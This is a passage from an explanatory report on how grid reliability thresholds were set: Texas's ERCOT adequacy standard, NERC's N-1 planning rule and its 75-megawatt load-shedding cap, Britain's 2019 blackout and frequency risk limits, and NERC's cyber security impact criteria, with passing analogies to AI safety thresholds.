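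Texas Industrial Energy Consumers urged the state's regulator in 2023 to set its standard this way. It proposed simulating EUE at several levels of spare capacity and multiplying each result by the value of lost load. The regulator could then find the point at which further capacity costs more than the outages it prevents. Without such a calculation, the group argued, the standard would be "plucked out of thin air." It also said that LOLE studies had repeatedly produced false alarms in Texas, and that every forced disconnection since the state opened its electricity market to competition had come from extreme weather and breakdowns, not a lack of capacity. This last argument is weaker than the rest, because an adequacy simulation should include breakdowns in extreme weather, and customers lose heating whether power stations are frozen or were never built.

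The economic approach is difficult to apply because the value of lost load varies from one customer to another and can rise as an outage goes on. The same household may also pay far more to keep the power on in a freeze than on a mild day. The industrial consumers conceded that estimates vary widely and are partly subjective, and that after the 2021 blackout Texans might reasonably choose to pay for more reliability than the calculation supports. The cost of new entry is also uncertain. In 2026 the consultants updating the Texas figure planned to assume that the strained market for gas turbines would return to normal.

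A fixed number avoids these arguments. Regulators can adopt it once, planners in different regions can compare results, and nobody has to put a price on a winter night without heating. Utilities cannot weaken the standard by citing a low estimate of how much their customers care about outages. These advantages probably explain why most regions have kept the number despite doubts about it. In an informal 2023 poll of more than 175 specialists, run for the task force behind Stenclik's report, 73 percent thought a new criterion was justified and 75 percent preferred a combination of measures. EUE was the most popular single measure, ahead of LOLE. Respondents also ranked ease of understanding among the three most important features of any replacement, which counts against most of the candidates.

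PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, planned a compromise. It would use EUE to judge how much each power source contributes to reliability, but would derive the permitted amount of EUE from the existing one-day-in-ten-years criterion. Anything arbitrary in that criterion would therefore carry over to the EUE limit.

### Texas's three limits

Texas kept the traditional figure and put two more limits beside it. The state's utility regulator adopted the standard in 2024 for the area run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator for most of the state. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region*, a simulation has to show that the grid meets all three:

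| Limit | Threshold | Simulations that may exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | on average, no more than one shortage in ten years | does not apply |
| Duration | each shortage shorter than 12 hours | 1 percent |
| Magnitude | load shed in the worst hour below what operators can safely rotate | 1 percent |

The rule calls its first limit LOLE, but the limit counts events, which makes it a different measure in the IEEE working group's terms. A shortage that runs past midnight counts once in Texas but twice under the usual criterion. The rule defines a shortage as capacity falling below firm load plus the minimum reserves that operators must hold, so that operators are forced to disconnect customers.

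The magnitude limit has the clearest engineering rationale of the three. When supply runs short, operators rotate outages among groups of customers. Above a certain total, too few other customers are left to take a turn, and the same people stay without power. ERCOT must work out that total with the regulator's staff and the transmission companies, and file it every year by December 1. It proposed 13,988 megawatts for 2026 and 14,509 for 2029, according to its summary of public comments (ERCOT, 2026). The second figure is the first scaled up for expected growth in demand. Most commenters accepted the 2026 figure, but several doubted the one for 2029, and some thought ERCOT had underestimated how much load it could rotate.

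The tolerances turn the second and third limits into risk thresholds that each specify a severity and a likelihood. If each simulation covers one year, no more than 100 of 10,000 simulated years may contain a shortage of twelve hours or longer. The regulator needed some tolerance because a large enough set of simulations will nearly always include a freak combination of weather and breakdowns. A public explainer by ERCOT (2024) omits the tolerances and describes the limits as maximums across all simulated outcomes, which would be much stricter.

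The new limits separate the two imaginary grids. Grid A passes all three. Grid B meets the frequency limit but fails the other two, because its shortage lasts a full twelve hours, exceeds 13,988 megawatts and occurs in about a tenth of simulated years, ten times the tolerance.

Some of the old problems remain. A grid with two tiny outages per decade still fails, as the industrial consumers complained, because the frequency limit counts shortages of any size. The rule also does not limit how bad the tolerated 1 percent can be, so a grid that expected a week-long blackout of the whole state once every 200 years would pass. One remedy is to cap the average severity of the worst outcomes. Another is to test a plan against particular disasters, whatever their probability. Tri-State, an electricity cooperative that supplies Colorado, takes the second approach by requiring its plans to meet extra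 limits on shortage hours and unserved energy during specified episodes of extreme weather.

Texas also decided against limiting the energy lost in shortages. The version under discussion in early 2024 would have capped the megawatt-hours lost in a severe shortage, as well as its duration and peak. The final rule requires ERCOT to report EUE but sets no threshold for it, so the measure that industrial consumers most wanted does not affect whether the grid meets the standard. They had also asked the regulator to reject LOLE entirely, but the regulator made frequency the first of the three limits.

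If the grid fails the test, nobody pays a penalty, but ERCOT has to explain the deficiency and propose changes to the electricity market, with their costs and a preferred option. An independent monitor reviews the proposals, and the regulator's staff make a recommendation. After this public debate about costs, the commissioners decide whether to change anything.

### A fixed limit and a disputed model

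ERCOT must run the test at least once every three years, starting in 2026. It did a trial run first, and the consultancy PowerGem presented the results on January 23, 2026. ERCOT's *February 2025 Update to WMS* (2026), which has the wrong year on its cover, reports that the grid would need about 15 gigawatts of "perfect capacity", meaning capacity that never breaks down, to meet all three limits in 2026. Real plants do break down, so Texas would need more than 15 gigawatts of them. Fifteen gigawatts is about a fifth of the highest demand ERCOT recorded in May 2026.

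The rehearsal also raised ERCOT's benchmark reserve margin. ERCOT's *July 2026 Update to WMS* (2026) gives provisional values of 22 percent in summer and 20 percent in winter, up from 13.75 percent. For a peak of 80,000 megawatts, the summer figure means 17,600 megawatts of spare capacity instead of 11,000.

These results depend heavily on assumptions that the rule does not specify. Earlier assessments treated every past weather year as equally likely to recur. ERCOT proposed giving recent years more weight, which lowered the calculated risk, mainly because the severe winter storms of 1983 and 1989 counted for less. Heavier weight on 2011, 2013, 2021 and 2023 offset part of the reduction. Nine of the eleven commenters who addressed the idea opposed it. Some wanted meteorologists to estimate the probabilities, and others wanted ERCOT to adjust only the most extreme years.

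Another dispute was over how well power plants are protected from freezing. Texas has required plants to prepare for extreme weather since the 2021 blackout, and earlier studies assumed that this prevents 85 percent of weather-related breakdowns. ERCOT wanted the assumed benefit to shrink as temperatures became more extreme. Seven of twelve commenters disagreed, and several said that a recent winter storm had shown no such decline. A few thought the figure should be higher, perhaps 95 percent. Power companies have an interest in assumptions that make their plants look dependable, but a single storm is weak evidence for either side.

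The choice of weather years alone could decide whether a grid passed or failed, even though no one in these disputes questioned the three limits. An outsider who knew the limits but not the model could not check the result. The rule therefore requires ERCOT to publish its proposed assumptions in advance, explain how they might affect the outcome, and allow at least 30 days for comments. This makes the disagreements public, though regulators still have to settle them.

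The largest uncertainty in 2026 was demand. Developers, many of them planning data centers, had asked to connect about 450 gigawatts of new load, several times the grid's peak demand. ERCOT's required forecasting method turned these requests into about 368 gigawatts of potential load, which few people in the industry found credible. Fourteen commenters supported waiting for a better forecast even if it delayed the assessment. On June 18 the regulator told ERCOT to base its forecast on projects far enough along to qualify as firm, according to ERCOT's monthly bulletin for June (ERCOT, 2026), and the first official assessment was delayed as a result. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that the assessment was still pending in August, when officials said that a pause on new data center connections could affect both it and the forecast.

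## The N-1 criterion and its 75-megawatt exception

The N-1 criterion is meant to prevent the failure of a single line from cutting off power, even in a region with plenty of power stations. It requires a grid with N components to keep working when any one of them fails. The criterion specifies which failures a grid must withstand, not how much harm is acceptable, so it needs a severity threshold only if exceptions are allowed. American utilities wanted an exception, and after more than six years of argument over how many customers they could plan to cut off, the cap was set at 75 megawatts.

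Much of the criterion's standing comes from the 1965 blackout. In Ontario, a relay (a device that disconnects a line when it senses trouble) tripped one of five lines carrying power north toward Toronto, although the line could safely have carried more. Its load moved to the other four, which tripped within seconds, leading to the blackout. Utilities in the northeastern United States then wrote common criteria for surviving such a loss, and NERC's voluntary guides later extended similar rules to the rest of the continent.

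### Simulating one failure at a time

Planners apply the criterion years ahead, under the TPL-001 standard. Each planner's computer model of its grid covers existing and planned equipment, forecast demand and, under NERC's *Reliability Standard TPL-001-4*, any known outage of at least six months. FERC worried that planners could therefore ignore shorter maintenance outages of important equipment, and the successor that NERC proposed in 2019 dropped the six-month item from the model's required contents.

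The planner first runs the model with everything working. It then removes one generator, line or transformer, calculates where the power flows instead, and checks the result against three kinds of limit. No remaining line or transformer may carry more than its rating. Voltage must stay within limits the planner has set in advance, including limits on how far and for how long it may dip just after a fault. The grid must also remain stable, meaning that its generators keep turning in step. The planner puts the component back, removes the next one and repeats the checks. If any failure breaches a limit, the planner must write a corrective action plan.

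Suppose three identical lines supply a town that draws 300 megawatts, and each can carry 140 megawatts in an emergency. Each normally carries 100, but if one fails, the other two must carry 150 each, so the town's supply fails the N-1 test. The utility could build a fourth line, or it could install equipment that disconnects customers using 20 megawatts as soon as a line fails, which leaves 140 on each remaining line. With that equipment, the grid would pass every check, even though some customers would lose power when a line failed.

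Grid planners call those 20 megawatts "non-consequential" load. Consequential load belongs to customers whom the failed equipment served directly, such as a village at the end of a single line, and they lose power whatever the planner decides. Non-consequential load is lost because someone chose to disconnect it or because equipment reacted to the disturbance. The 75-megawatt cap counts only non-consequential load and excludes customers who have agreed to interruptions.

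### The planning table

TPL-001 covers more than single failures. A table in the standard lists a normal condition, P0, and seven categories of failure. The grid must stay stable and within its limits in each one, but the rules on cutting off other customers differ.

| Category | What fails | Planned cuts to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | None |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer or similar component | Up to 75 MW, with review |
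| P2 | A line opens without a fault | Up to 75 MW, with review |
| P2 | A fault inside a substation, on a section of busbar or in most circuit breakers | None above 300 kV, no cap at lower voltages |
| P3 | A generator, then another component after operators have adjusted the grid | Up to 75 MW, with review |
| P4 | A fault, and a circuit breaker that sticks | None above 300 kV, no cap at lower voltages |
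| P5 | A fault, and a protective relay that fails | None above 300 kV, no cap at lower voltages |
| P6 | Two components other than generators, with time to adjust in between | No cap |
| P7 | Two lines on the same towers, or both halves of a direct-current link | No cap |

The standard also lists extreme events, such as the loss of a whole substation, of every line along one route, or of two power stations because a gas pipeline has failed. It names wildfire, severe weather and a successful cyberattack as possible causes. Planners must simulate the extreme events they expect to be worst. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less damaging, but the standard does not require them to build anything. A grid can therefore comply with TPL-001 even if its planners have shown that a particular cyberattack would cause a cascade.

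### Six years of argument over a footnote

The exception for load shedding began as footnote "b" to the table. The original wording let utilities interrupt "some local Network customers" in "certain areas" as long as the wider grid was unaffected. It set no limit on how many customers or which areas.

In Order 693, its March 2007 decision on NERC's first standards, FERC said that planners should not rely on shedding non-consequential load after a single failure, and told NERC to clarify the footnote. Three years later, NERC had still not done so, and FERC set a deadline. In June 2010, FERC softened its position, saying it would accept case-by-case exceptions at the "fringes" of a grid if utilities could justify them technically.

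In March 2011, NERC responded with a procedure that set no numerical limit. A utility could plan to cut off customers if it documented the circumstances and the alternatives, and took the plan through an open stakeholder process. NERC argued that grids and local regulations varied too much for one limit, and that it had no data to support any particular figure. Neither NERC nor its regional bodies would judge the merits of these decisions. Auditors would check only that a stakeholder process had taken place.

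FERC sent the proposal back in April 2012 in Order 762. FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2012) calls the footnote vague and potentially unenforceable. A planner who found that losing one transformer would overload others could plan to disconnect customers until the overload disappeared, and do the same for every weak point without anyone adding up the total. Utilities might run the process differently in each region, and FERC could not tell whether different outcomes reflected different grids or arbitrary choices. A utility could also hold a meeting, listen to the participants and then approve its own plan.

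NERC had argued that cutting off local customers was an economic question about quality of service, not one of reliability. State regulators also said that decisions about retail customers were theirs to make. FERC replied that a rule requiring the grid to survive one failure and still supply its customers means little if the planner can redefine which customers it has to supply. California's State Water Project, which runs large pumps, gave an example that supported FERC's point. It reported that its transmission planner had relied on cutting off the pumps instead of upgrading the grid, and had never told the project.

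In the order, FERC acknowledged the difficulty of choosing a number. It had suggested borrowing one from an existing rule, such as the federal emergency form, but every commenter on the idea opposed it. Several utilities predicted that any permitted amount would become the default solution. FERC agreed that this was a problem with using a figure on its own, since planners allowed to shed 50 megawatts might choose that first for every problem. It also rejected a percentage of peak demand, the kind of measure that ENTSO-E uses to grade blackouts. Peak demand in PJM's area was close to 160,000 megawatts, so even 1 percent would have let a planner cut off 1,600 megawatts, as much as some towns or cities use.

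FERC instead suggested a numerical cap with case-by-case review below it. The same day, it proposed to reject a much larger rewrite of the planning standards, mainly because the rewrite contained the same footnote.

### Where the 75 megawatts came from

FERC had also asked NERC how often utilities used the exception. NERC had only informal assessments suggesting that use "would not be widespread," so FERC ordered a survey. To meet the schedule, NERC (2012) cut the comment period on its draft questions from 45 days to 21. One commenter wanted the survey to ask what it would cost to avoid each interruption, because a small one can sometimes be the most expensive to avoid.

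During the survey, the drafting team circulated a new footnote with the cap written as "x" megawatts. The results showed no use of the exception above 75 megawatts, and the team replaced the "x" with 75, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2012). FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013) gives the survey maximum as approximately 75 megawatts and the average as approximately 25 in a footnote.

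The 75-megawatt cap reflects what utilities were already doing. Nobody calculated the harm from losing that much power or asked the people affected what they would tolerate.

Utilities and regulators criticized the 75-megawatt figure when it went out for comment in October 2012. The association of state utility regulators said it rested on anecdotes from five respondents. The drafting team replied in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* that every transmission planner in the continental United States had supplied data. Both statements could be true if only five planners had anything to report. A group of electricity cooperatives pointed out that one existing arrangement involved 75.2 megawatts and would immediately break the new rule. The team answered that its figure matched the data "within reasonable limits," but the arrangement would still exceed the hard cap.

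Others wanted a higher limit. The Tennessee Valley Authority and a group of Midwestern utilities proposed 100 megawatts, the level at which deliberate load shedding triggers a federal emergency report. The public utility in Snohomish County, Washington, wanted 300. In comments collected by NERC, it argued that the survey had asked about past use under the old table, while the new table added kinds of failure that would make the exception necessary more often. The team refused to go above what the survey had found, saying that FERC might see a higher limit as settling for the lowest common denominator.

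Many opposed any cap. A group of mostly western utilities warned that a stated maximum would create a "safe harbor" and make it harder for planners to resist smaller cuts. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council called 75 megawatts arbitrary and saw no reason to force a utility to build if the regulator responsible for the customers accepted a larger cut. Snohomish said some communities might pay $100 million to avoid losing 76 megawatts once in twenty years, but many could not justify the expense. ERCOT, by contrast, thought planners should not shed such load at all after a single failure.

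Midwestern utilities asked the drafting team whether three companies with customers at one substation would each get a separate 75-megawatt allowance. The team answered that the cap applies to the total load, regardless of who owns it. Otherwise, a utility could have stayed under the cap by dividing its customers among subsidiaries.

### The rule FERC approved

In October 2013, FERC issued Order 786 approving the combined standard, in which footnote "b" had become footnote 12. For American utilities, planned non-consequential load loss in the near-term planning period may "in no case" exceed 75 megawatts (Federal Register, 2013). Outside the United States, mainly in Canada, local authorities set the limit.

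For every use of the exception below the cap, the utility must hold an open stakeholder process with advance notice, written answers to questions and a way to resolve disputes. It must provide eight kinds of information, including how many megawatts it would cut, how often and for how long, the effect on the community's health and safety, and the alternatives it rejected. It need not repeat the process each year unless conditions change materially.

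A planned cut needs further review if it is at least 25 megawatts or if the failure is on equipment above 300 kilovolts. The utility must then make sure that the regulators responsible for retail service do not object, and afterward ask NERC whether the plan could harm the wider grid. In the example of the town with three lines, a 20-megawatt cut would need only the stakeholder process. If demand grew from 300 to 306 megawatts, the cut would rise to 26 and trigger the extra review. If demand stayed at 300 but each line could carry only 110 megawatts, the utility would have to cut 80, which the rule forbids, so it would have to build more capacity.

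MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, complained that it was unclear which bodies had to "not object." A state utility commission might agree to a plan that another state agency could later disrupt. FERC declined to define the phrase because each state divides these responsibilities differently. It told NERC to report on how the reviews worked in practice.

### Who used it

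NERC's *Informational Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2018) reports that about 200 planners, roughly three quarters of those in the United States, replied to the survey, and that four had used the exception or intended to.

One Midwestern utility planned to cut power to rural homes and farms using about 56 megawatts, which it expected to happen once every 11 or 12 years for half an hour or less. The alternative was a second line costing about $20 million. If everyone lost power for the full half hour, each event would leave 28 megawatt-hours undelivered, or about 97 megawatt-hours over a 40-year line life. The line would cost roughly $205,000 for each megawatt-hour it saved, before interest. Only customers who valued electricity extraordinarily highly would pay that, which supports Snohomish's argument that the economics of these cases vary widely.

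Another Midwestern utility had a scheme covering 31 megawatts that predated the new standard. A cooperative in the Southwest Power Pool region planned to cut less than 25 megawatts while it upgraded its network. The fourth, in the Southeast, planned a cut of just under 25 megawatts affecting about 5,000 customers, possibly including fire and ambulance stations, until the summer of 2019. Upgrading the line would have cost about $6 million. The failure the plan covered had happened once since 2009 and lasted 52 seconds.

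Planners therefore rarely used the exception, and 75 megawatts did not become the default that some had feared. But the survey does not show that the reviews worked, because nobody had yet asked NERC for a ruling. Two of the four plans were below the 25-megawatt trigger, one of them only just, but four cases are too few to tell whether the trigger influenced their size. NERC also left out of the survey any load shedding in categories where the table sets no cap, or under a seven-year transitional allowance, so total planned shedding was probably larger.

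### What the criterion leaves out

N-1 applies the same test to every failure on its list, regardless of how likely it is. A utility may therefore have to spend as much to prepare for losing a transformer that might fail once in fifty years as for losing a line that lightning hits every summer.

The Northeast council showed that the planning table doesn't fix this. On the highest-voltage lines, a utility may plan to cut up to 75 megawatts of load after an ordinary single failure but none after a fault with a stuck breaker, which is rarer. It may cut any amount when two lines on the same towers fail, although the council considered that more frequent than a stuck breaker. Limits based on expected harm would not follow this pattern. The drafting team replied that it had no mandate to reconsider where the footnote applied.

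The larger weakness of the N-1 criterion is failures that happen together. If a grid has 1,000 major components and each fails independently once every five years, the grid has 200 failures a year. After any one of them, the chance of another within the 30 minutes operators generally have to recover is about 1.1 percent, so this would happen roughly twice a year. Most such pairs would be far apart on the grid and harmless. But real failures aren't independent, because a storm can hit many lines at once and a single design flaw can disable every device that shares it. Any rule that plans for one failure at a time, including one applied to AI safeguards, is weakest against failures with a common cause.

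### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Shortly before 5 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Grids routinely withstand such strikes, and here the protection worked as designed and the line was back in service within about 20 seconds.

This time, the Hornsea offshore wind farm dropped 737 megawatts almost at once because its control system reacted badly to the voltage disturbance. A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant also tripped, removing another 244 megawatts. Small generators on local networks, set to disconnect when they sensed a sudden change, removed about 500 more. The grid had lost nearly 1,500 megawatts, but the operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserves, enough for the largest single loss it expected.

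The reserves nevertheless stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz, below the normal 50. About a minute after the lightning, a gas turbine at Little Barford also tripped, removing another 210 megawatts. Frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, the level at which automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers, and about 1.1 million lost power. The networks reconnected them within about 45 minutes, but some trains would not restart without a technician, and passengers were stuck for hours.

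The operator had planned for each loss by itself, but together they were too large. The small generators made matters worse because the reserve calculation did not allow for so many of them disconnecting at the same time as the big plants. The regulator, Ofgem, found faults at both large generators, and their owners each agreed to pay £4.5 million.

### Tolerated frequencies instead of a list

Holding enough reserves for every conceivable combination of failures would be very expensive. Great Britain instead changed its security standard so that the grid operator must publish a *Frequency Risk and Control Report*, consult on it and have Ofgem approve it. The operator estimates how often different losses will happen, including large plants that trip together with small ones, and simulates how far frequency would fall. The first edition, in 2021, attached a tolerated likelihood to each depth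 of deviation:

| Frequency reached | Tolerated likelihood in the 2021 edition |
|---|---|
| 49.2 to 49.5 hertz, for up to a minute | Twice a year |
| 48.8 to 49.2 hertz | Once in 22 years |
| 47.75 to 48.8 hertz (customers lose power) | Once in 270 years |
| Above 50.5 hertz | Once in 1,100 years |

Unlike N-1, these risk thresholds allow the operator to leave a rare single failure partly uncovered and spend the money on a likelier combination.

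The operator chose them by comparing packages of precautions. It can buy faster reserves, pay for more spinning machines to slow any fall in frequency, or pay the largest generators to reduce their output so that losing one matters less. For each package it estimates the yearly cost and the remaining risk, then looks for the point beyond which spending more adds little reliability. For instance, if an extra £100 million a year cut the risk of disconnections from once in 20 years to once in 25, each event avoided would cost £10 billion, which few people would think worth paying.

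The method depends on estimated probabilities that would take centuries to check directly. Britain had also automatically disconnected customers in May 2008, when two large power stations tripped within minutes of each other. If such events happened once in 270 years, the chance of two or more in the twelve years from 2008 to 2019 would be about one in a thousand. The 2021 figure could still be right, because the grid had changed. By then the operator had begun buying reserves that respond within a second, and owners of small generators were replacing the settings that had made them disconnect. But the estimate depends on those changes working as the model assumes. In 2023 the operator was confident enough to relax another precaution, lowering the minimum inertia (the energy stored in spinning machines) from 140 to 120 gigavolt-ampere-seconds.

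## Fixed numbers in place of self-assessment in grid security rules

The N-1 criterion and Britain's frequency limits deal mostly with equipment that fails by chance. Cyber security rules have to deal with attackers, who choose what to break, and past records don't show how often they will succeed. NERC at first left each utility to judge which of its own facilities an attacker could use to harm the grid. Many utilities found none, and NERC replaced their judgment with fixed numerical criteria.

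### How utilities graded themselves

In January 2008 FERC approved eight mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The first, CIP-002, required each utility to write its own method for assessing risk, apply it once a year, and list its "critical assets", meaning facilities whose loss or damage would affect the reliability of the bulk grid. The utility then listed the computers and networks essential to running them. The other seven standards, which covered network perimeters, staff access, recovery plans and so on, protected only the equipment on this second list.

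A utility with an empty list therefore had very little to do except have a senior manager approve the list every year. Utilities had a financial reason to find few critical assets, much as AI companies that set their own thresholds have a reason to set them high.

Assante (2009), NERC's chief security officer, reported the results of its survey for the second half of 2008 in a letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*. Of the companies that replied, 31 percent had named at least one critical asset and 23 percent at least one critical computer system. Those totals did not surprise him, because most small companies own nothing of high priority. He was more concerned that only 29 percent of the companies that own or operate power plants had named an asset, and that fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners had. In two groups of companies on NERC's implementation schedule,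 73 percent had named none, and he promised to investigate whether that was possible.

These percentages count companies, so they do not show how much equipment was unprotected. Later equipment figures show that utilities had listed 270 substations of 500 kilovolts or more as critical, whereas a rule covering all substations of that size would have included 437.

Assante thought many engineers were wrongly applying N-1 thinking to attacks. A grid that can survive the loss of any one component seems to have few critical components, but an attacker may take over every device in one or several substations at once, and may misuse equipment instead of just switching it off. He also suspected that utilities had begun by assuming nothing was critical and then added items. He suggested they start with everything on the list and remove only what they could show was harmless.

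FERC (2009) called the survey results a significant concern and pointed to the discretion the standards gave utilities. It had already directed NERC to have outsiders review and approve each utility's list. In February 2011, NERC proposed to abolish the self-assessments.

### Seventeen criteria and a 1,500-megawatt line

The new CIP-002 contained seventeen criteria that every utility had to apply as a checklist. A power plant was critical if its units could together produce 1,500 megawatts or more. All transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or above was critical, as was equipment at 300 kilovolts or above in a substation connected at that voltage to at least three others.

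FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) proposed approving the change, arguing that utilities share one connected system, so a careless method at one company can expose careful ones. Auditors would also find it easier to check one set of criteria than a different method at every company. FERC approved the criteria in Order 761 in April 2012.

The 1,500-megawatt threshold came from the largest reserves that grid operators keep ready to replace a sudden loss of generation. According to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), NERC's drafting team then checked the figure against federal data and found that it would cover about 146 generators with 29 percent of the country's installed capacity. The threshold has a better engineering basis than the 75-megawatt cap on planned load shedding, which NERC took from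 what utilities were already doing. But the reserves are meant for one large failure, and Assante had warned in his letter against assuming a single failure when the cause is an attack.

A further rule narrowed the criterion for power plants to computer systems that several units share and that could disrupt 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes. At a plant with four 500-megawatt units, each with its own control system, an attacker who breaks into one system can stop only 500 megawatts, so none of the four systems counts. A system shared by three of the units would count. A system that controls coal deliveries may be essential, but it would not count if the plant could run for hours without it. The rule gives owners a reason to separate their control systems, which also limits the damage from one break-in.

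The criteria increased the number of control centers on the critical list from 425 to 553, about three quarters of the total. They also removed some smaller plants that utilities had listed voluntarily.

FERC saw another danger in a single public cutoff, which is that it tells an attacker which kinds of facilities have no mandatory protection. Version 5 of the standards, which FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) approved as Order 791, replaced the yes-or-no test with three levels. Utilities moved straight to it from version 3, so version 4 never took effect. The levels apply to computer systems, according to the facility they serve:

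| Impact level | Typical facilities | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large control centers | The full set of security standards |
| Medium | Plants of 1,500 MW or more, 500-kilovolt substations, many smaller control centers | Most of the same requirements |
| Low | Everything else in the bulk grid | A short list of basic controls |

Version 5 uses a point system for substations between 200 and 499 kilovolts. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts scores 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts scores 1,300. A substation connected to at least three others is medium impact if its total exceeds 3,000. With four 230-kilovolt lines, such a substation scores 2,800 and is low impact, and a fifth line would make it medium impact.

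### Facilities below the line

Two utilities opposed the numbers in their comments on FERC's 2011 proposal. Hydro-Québec said that megawatts and voltages do not show whether a facility matters to reliability, and wanted to keep the self-assessments alongside the criteria. NV Energy, a Nevada utility, complained that the 500-kilovolt rule would capture lines that ran to only one destination. FERC replied that NERC had given a reason for its values and that the law required FERC to respect NERC's technical expertise.

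The opposite complaint was that the thresholds leave out some facilities. A plant of 1,499 megawatts falls below the threshold, and FERC confirmed in Order 761 that FERC, NERC and regional bodies could not add such a plant to the list. Utility trade associations wanted this limit on regulators' discretion, because otherwise a company could pass the checklist and still fail its audit. Utilities may protect more than the rule requires, and NERC can issue alerts recommending that they do.

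The criteria did allow some judgment. A plant of any size counted as critical if grid planners had found that it was necessary to avoid serious harm to reliability. MISO, the central US grid operator, objected that planners had little guidance for such decisions, that owners could not appeal, and that some owners might retire a plant to avoid the cost of protecting it. FERC answered that planners already made these findings for other standards and that owners could ask to recover their costs through their rates.

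The most serious objection was that someone could attack many small facilities at once. Six 400-megawatt plants are each far below the threshold, but together they produce 2,400 megawatts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) that the analysis behind the threshold had not considered a coordinated attack on scattered targets. The analysis had assumed that a nearby region could replace the lost power, according to Federal Times' *Is there a plan to protect the electric grid from cyberattacks* (2019). An attack in several regions at once could leave no neighbor with power to spare.

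The categories also leave out harm outside the grid. A transformer fire at one substation cut power to London's Heathrow Airport for 18 hours and disrupted flights around the world. *CIP low impact from the ground up*, an article by ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's six regional bodies, notes that this substation would probably be low impact under the American criteria.

### The 2026 revisions

FERC took about six and a half years to act fully on GAO's point. It asked for public comments in 2020, a NERC team recommended changes in 2022, and NERC submitted a new standard in December 2024. FERC (2026) approved it in March in Order 918. The 1,500-megawatt threshold remains, but once the standard takes effect, owners of low-impact systems that outsiders can reach over a network will have to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic.

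Two commenters on the draft thought this was too weak. Tammer Haddad argued that requiring owners to detect intruders but not to respond gives intruders time to settle in, and cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking campaign. Michael Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and barriers to stop an attacker moving from a small system into a larger one. FERC replied that owners must already have incident response plans and that NERC was working on better guidance. FERC estimated the one-time cost at about $34,000 for each of 406 small companies, which helps explain why the rules for the lowest category stay light.

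NERC's own *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) concludes that most of the technology that runs the grid is now outside the medium and high impact levels, partly because many small wind, solar and battery plants have replaced a few large ones. It recommends extending multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and reassessing the remaining risk from low-impact systems.

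In January 2026, utilities were still using version 5.1a of CIP-002, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2026). FERC (2026) approved version 8 in March. Version 8 clarifies that a company has a control center if it can control transmission equipment at two or more sites, whether or not it has the authority to do so. It also adds a threshold of 6,000 points, based on the lines each center controls, to separate medium-impact from low-impact control centers.

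NERC tested the 6,000-point threshold by simulating power flows for 22 companies, some above it and some below. No simulation showed enough harm to the grid to justify a medium rating. The test supports leaving companies below 6,000 points in the low category, but it does not show why the line should be at 6,000 and not higher. The new version cannot take effect before the related changes in Order 919, which let utilities run several virtual computers on one machine. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for those changes.

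### Which equipment belongs to the bulk grid

The categories apply only to equipment that is part of the "bulk electric system", and FERC and the industry had a similar dispute over that term. NERC's original definition covered equipment generally operated at 100 kilovolts or higher, but it let each regional body settle the details. Most regions used the 100-kilovolt figure. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council instead used a material impact test, which counted a substation only if a simulated severe fault there caused significant harm outside the local area. A 138-kilovolt line could therefore be subject to federal standards in one region but not in another.

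The northeastern test measured the effect that the standards are meant to prevent, whereas voltage is only a rough guide to it. But the test's results depended on engineers' assumptions about the fault and on what they called "local" and "significant". In Order 743, in November 2010, FERC found the test too subjective and told NERC to end regional discretion. It favored a 100-kilovolt threshold with a process for exemptions, though NERC could propose something equally effective. Equipment below the highest voltages can cause large blackouts, such as one in Florida in February 2008 that began with a fault at 138 kilovolts.

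Northeastern utilities and state regulators objected that they would have to spend money on lines that only served local customers. NERC's new definition, which FERC approved in Order 773 in December 2012, addressed much of this objection with written exclusions, such as those for some local networks and for lines that branch off the grid to serve customers at the end. It adds generators above 20 megavolt-amperes (a measure of capacity close to megawatts) and plants above 75 megavolt-amperes in total, if they connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

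Owners can also apply for an exception for a particular piece of equipment. They submit engineering studies to their regional body, which makes a recommendation, and NERC decides. A regional body can use the same process to bring in equipment below 100 kilovolts that the grid needs. The 100-kilovolt threshold settles most cases with little work, and anyone who disputes the result has to provide evidence. CIP-002 has no such process, so a regulator cannot move a 1,400-megawatt plant up a level, even with strong evidence.

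### Evidence, audits and penalties

About 1,670 American companies must comply with the security standards. They keep documents showing what they did, which auditors from the regional bodies use to judge compliance, and do not routinely send proof to NERC. Companies can choose what records to keep, although each standard gives examples. In its comments on FERC's 2011 proposal, the transmission company ITC described a three-year audit cycle. That cycle applies to companies that operate the grid in real time, and others can go longer between audits.

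An auditor can check a plant's rated capacity in minutes, but has to rely on the owner's engineering analysis to determine whether a shared computer could disrupt 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes.

NERC gives each requirement a risk factor, for how much harm a violation could do, and severity levels, for how badly a company missed the requirement. Together they set the starting range for a fine. Under NERC's first severity levels for the fixed criteria, a company that made no list of critical assets committed a severe violation, but no level applied to one that made a list and left off a plant that met the criteria. FERC told NERC to fix this because the other security rules would not apply to a plant missing from the list.

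Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.58 million by 2025. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the security standards, without naming the company.

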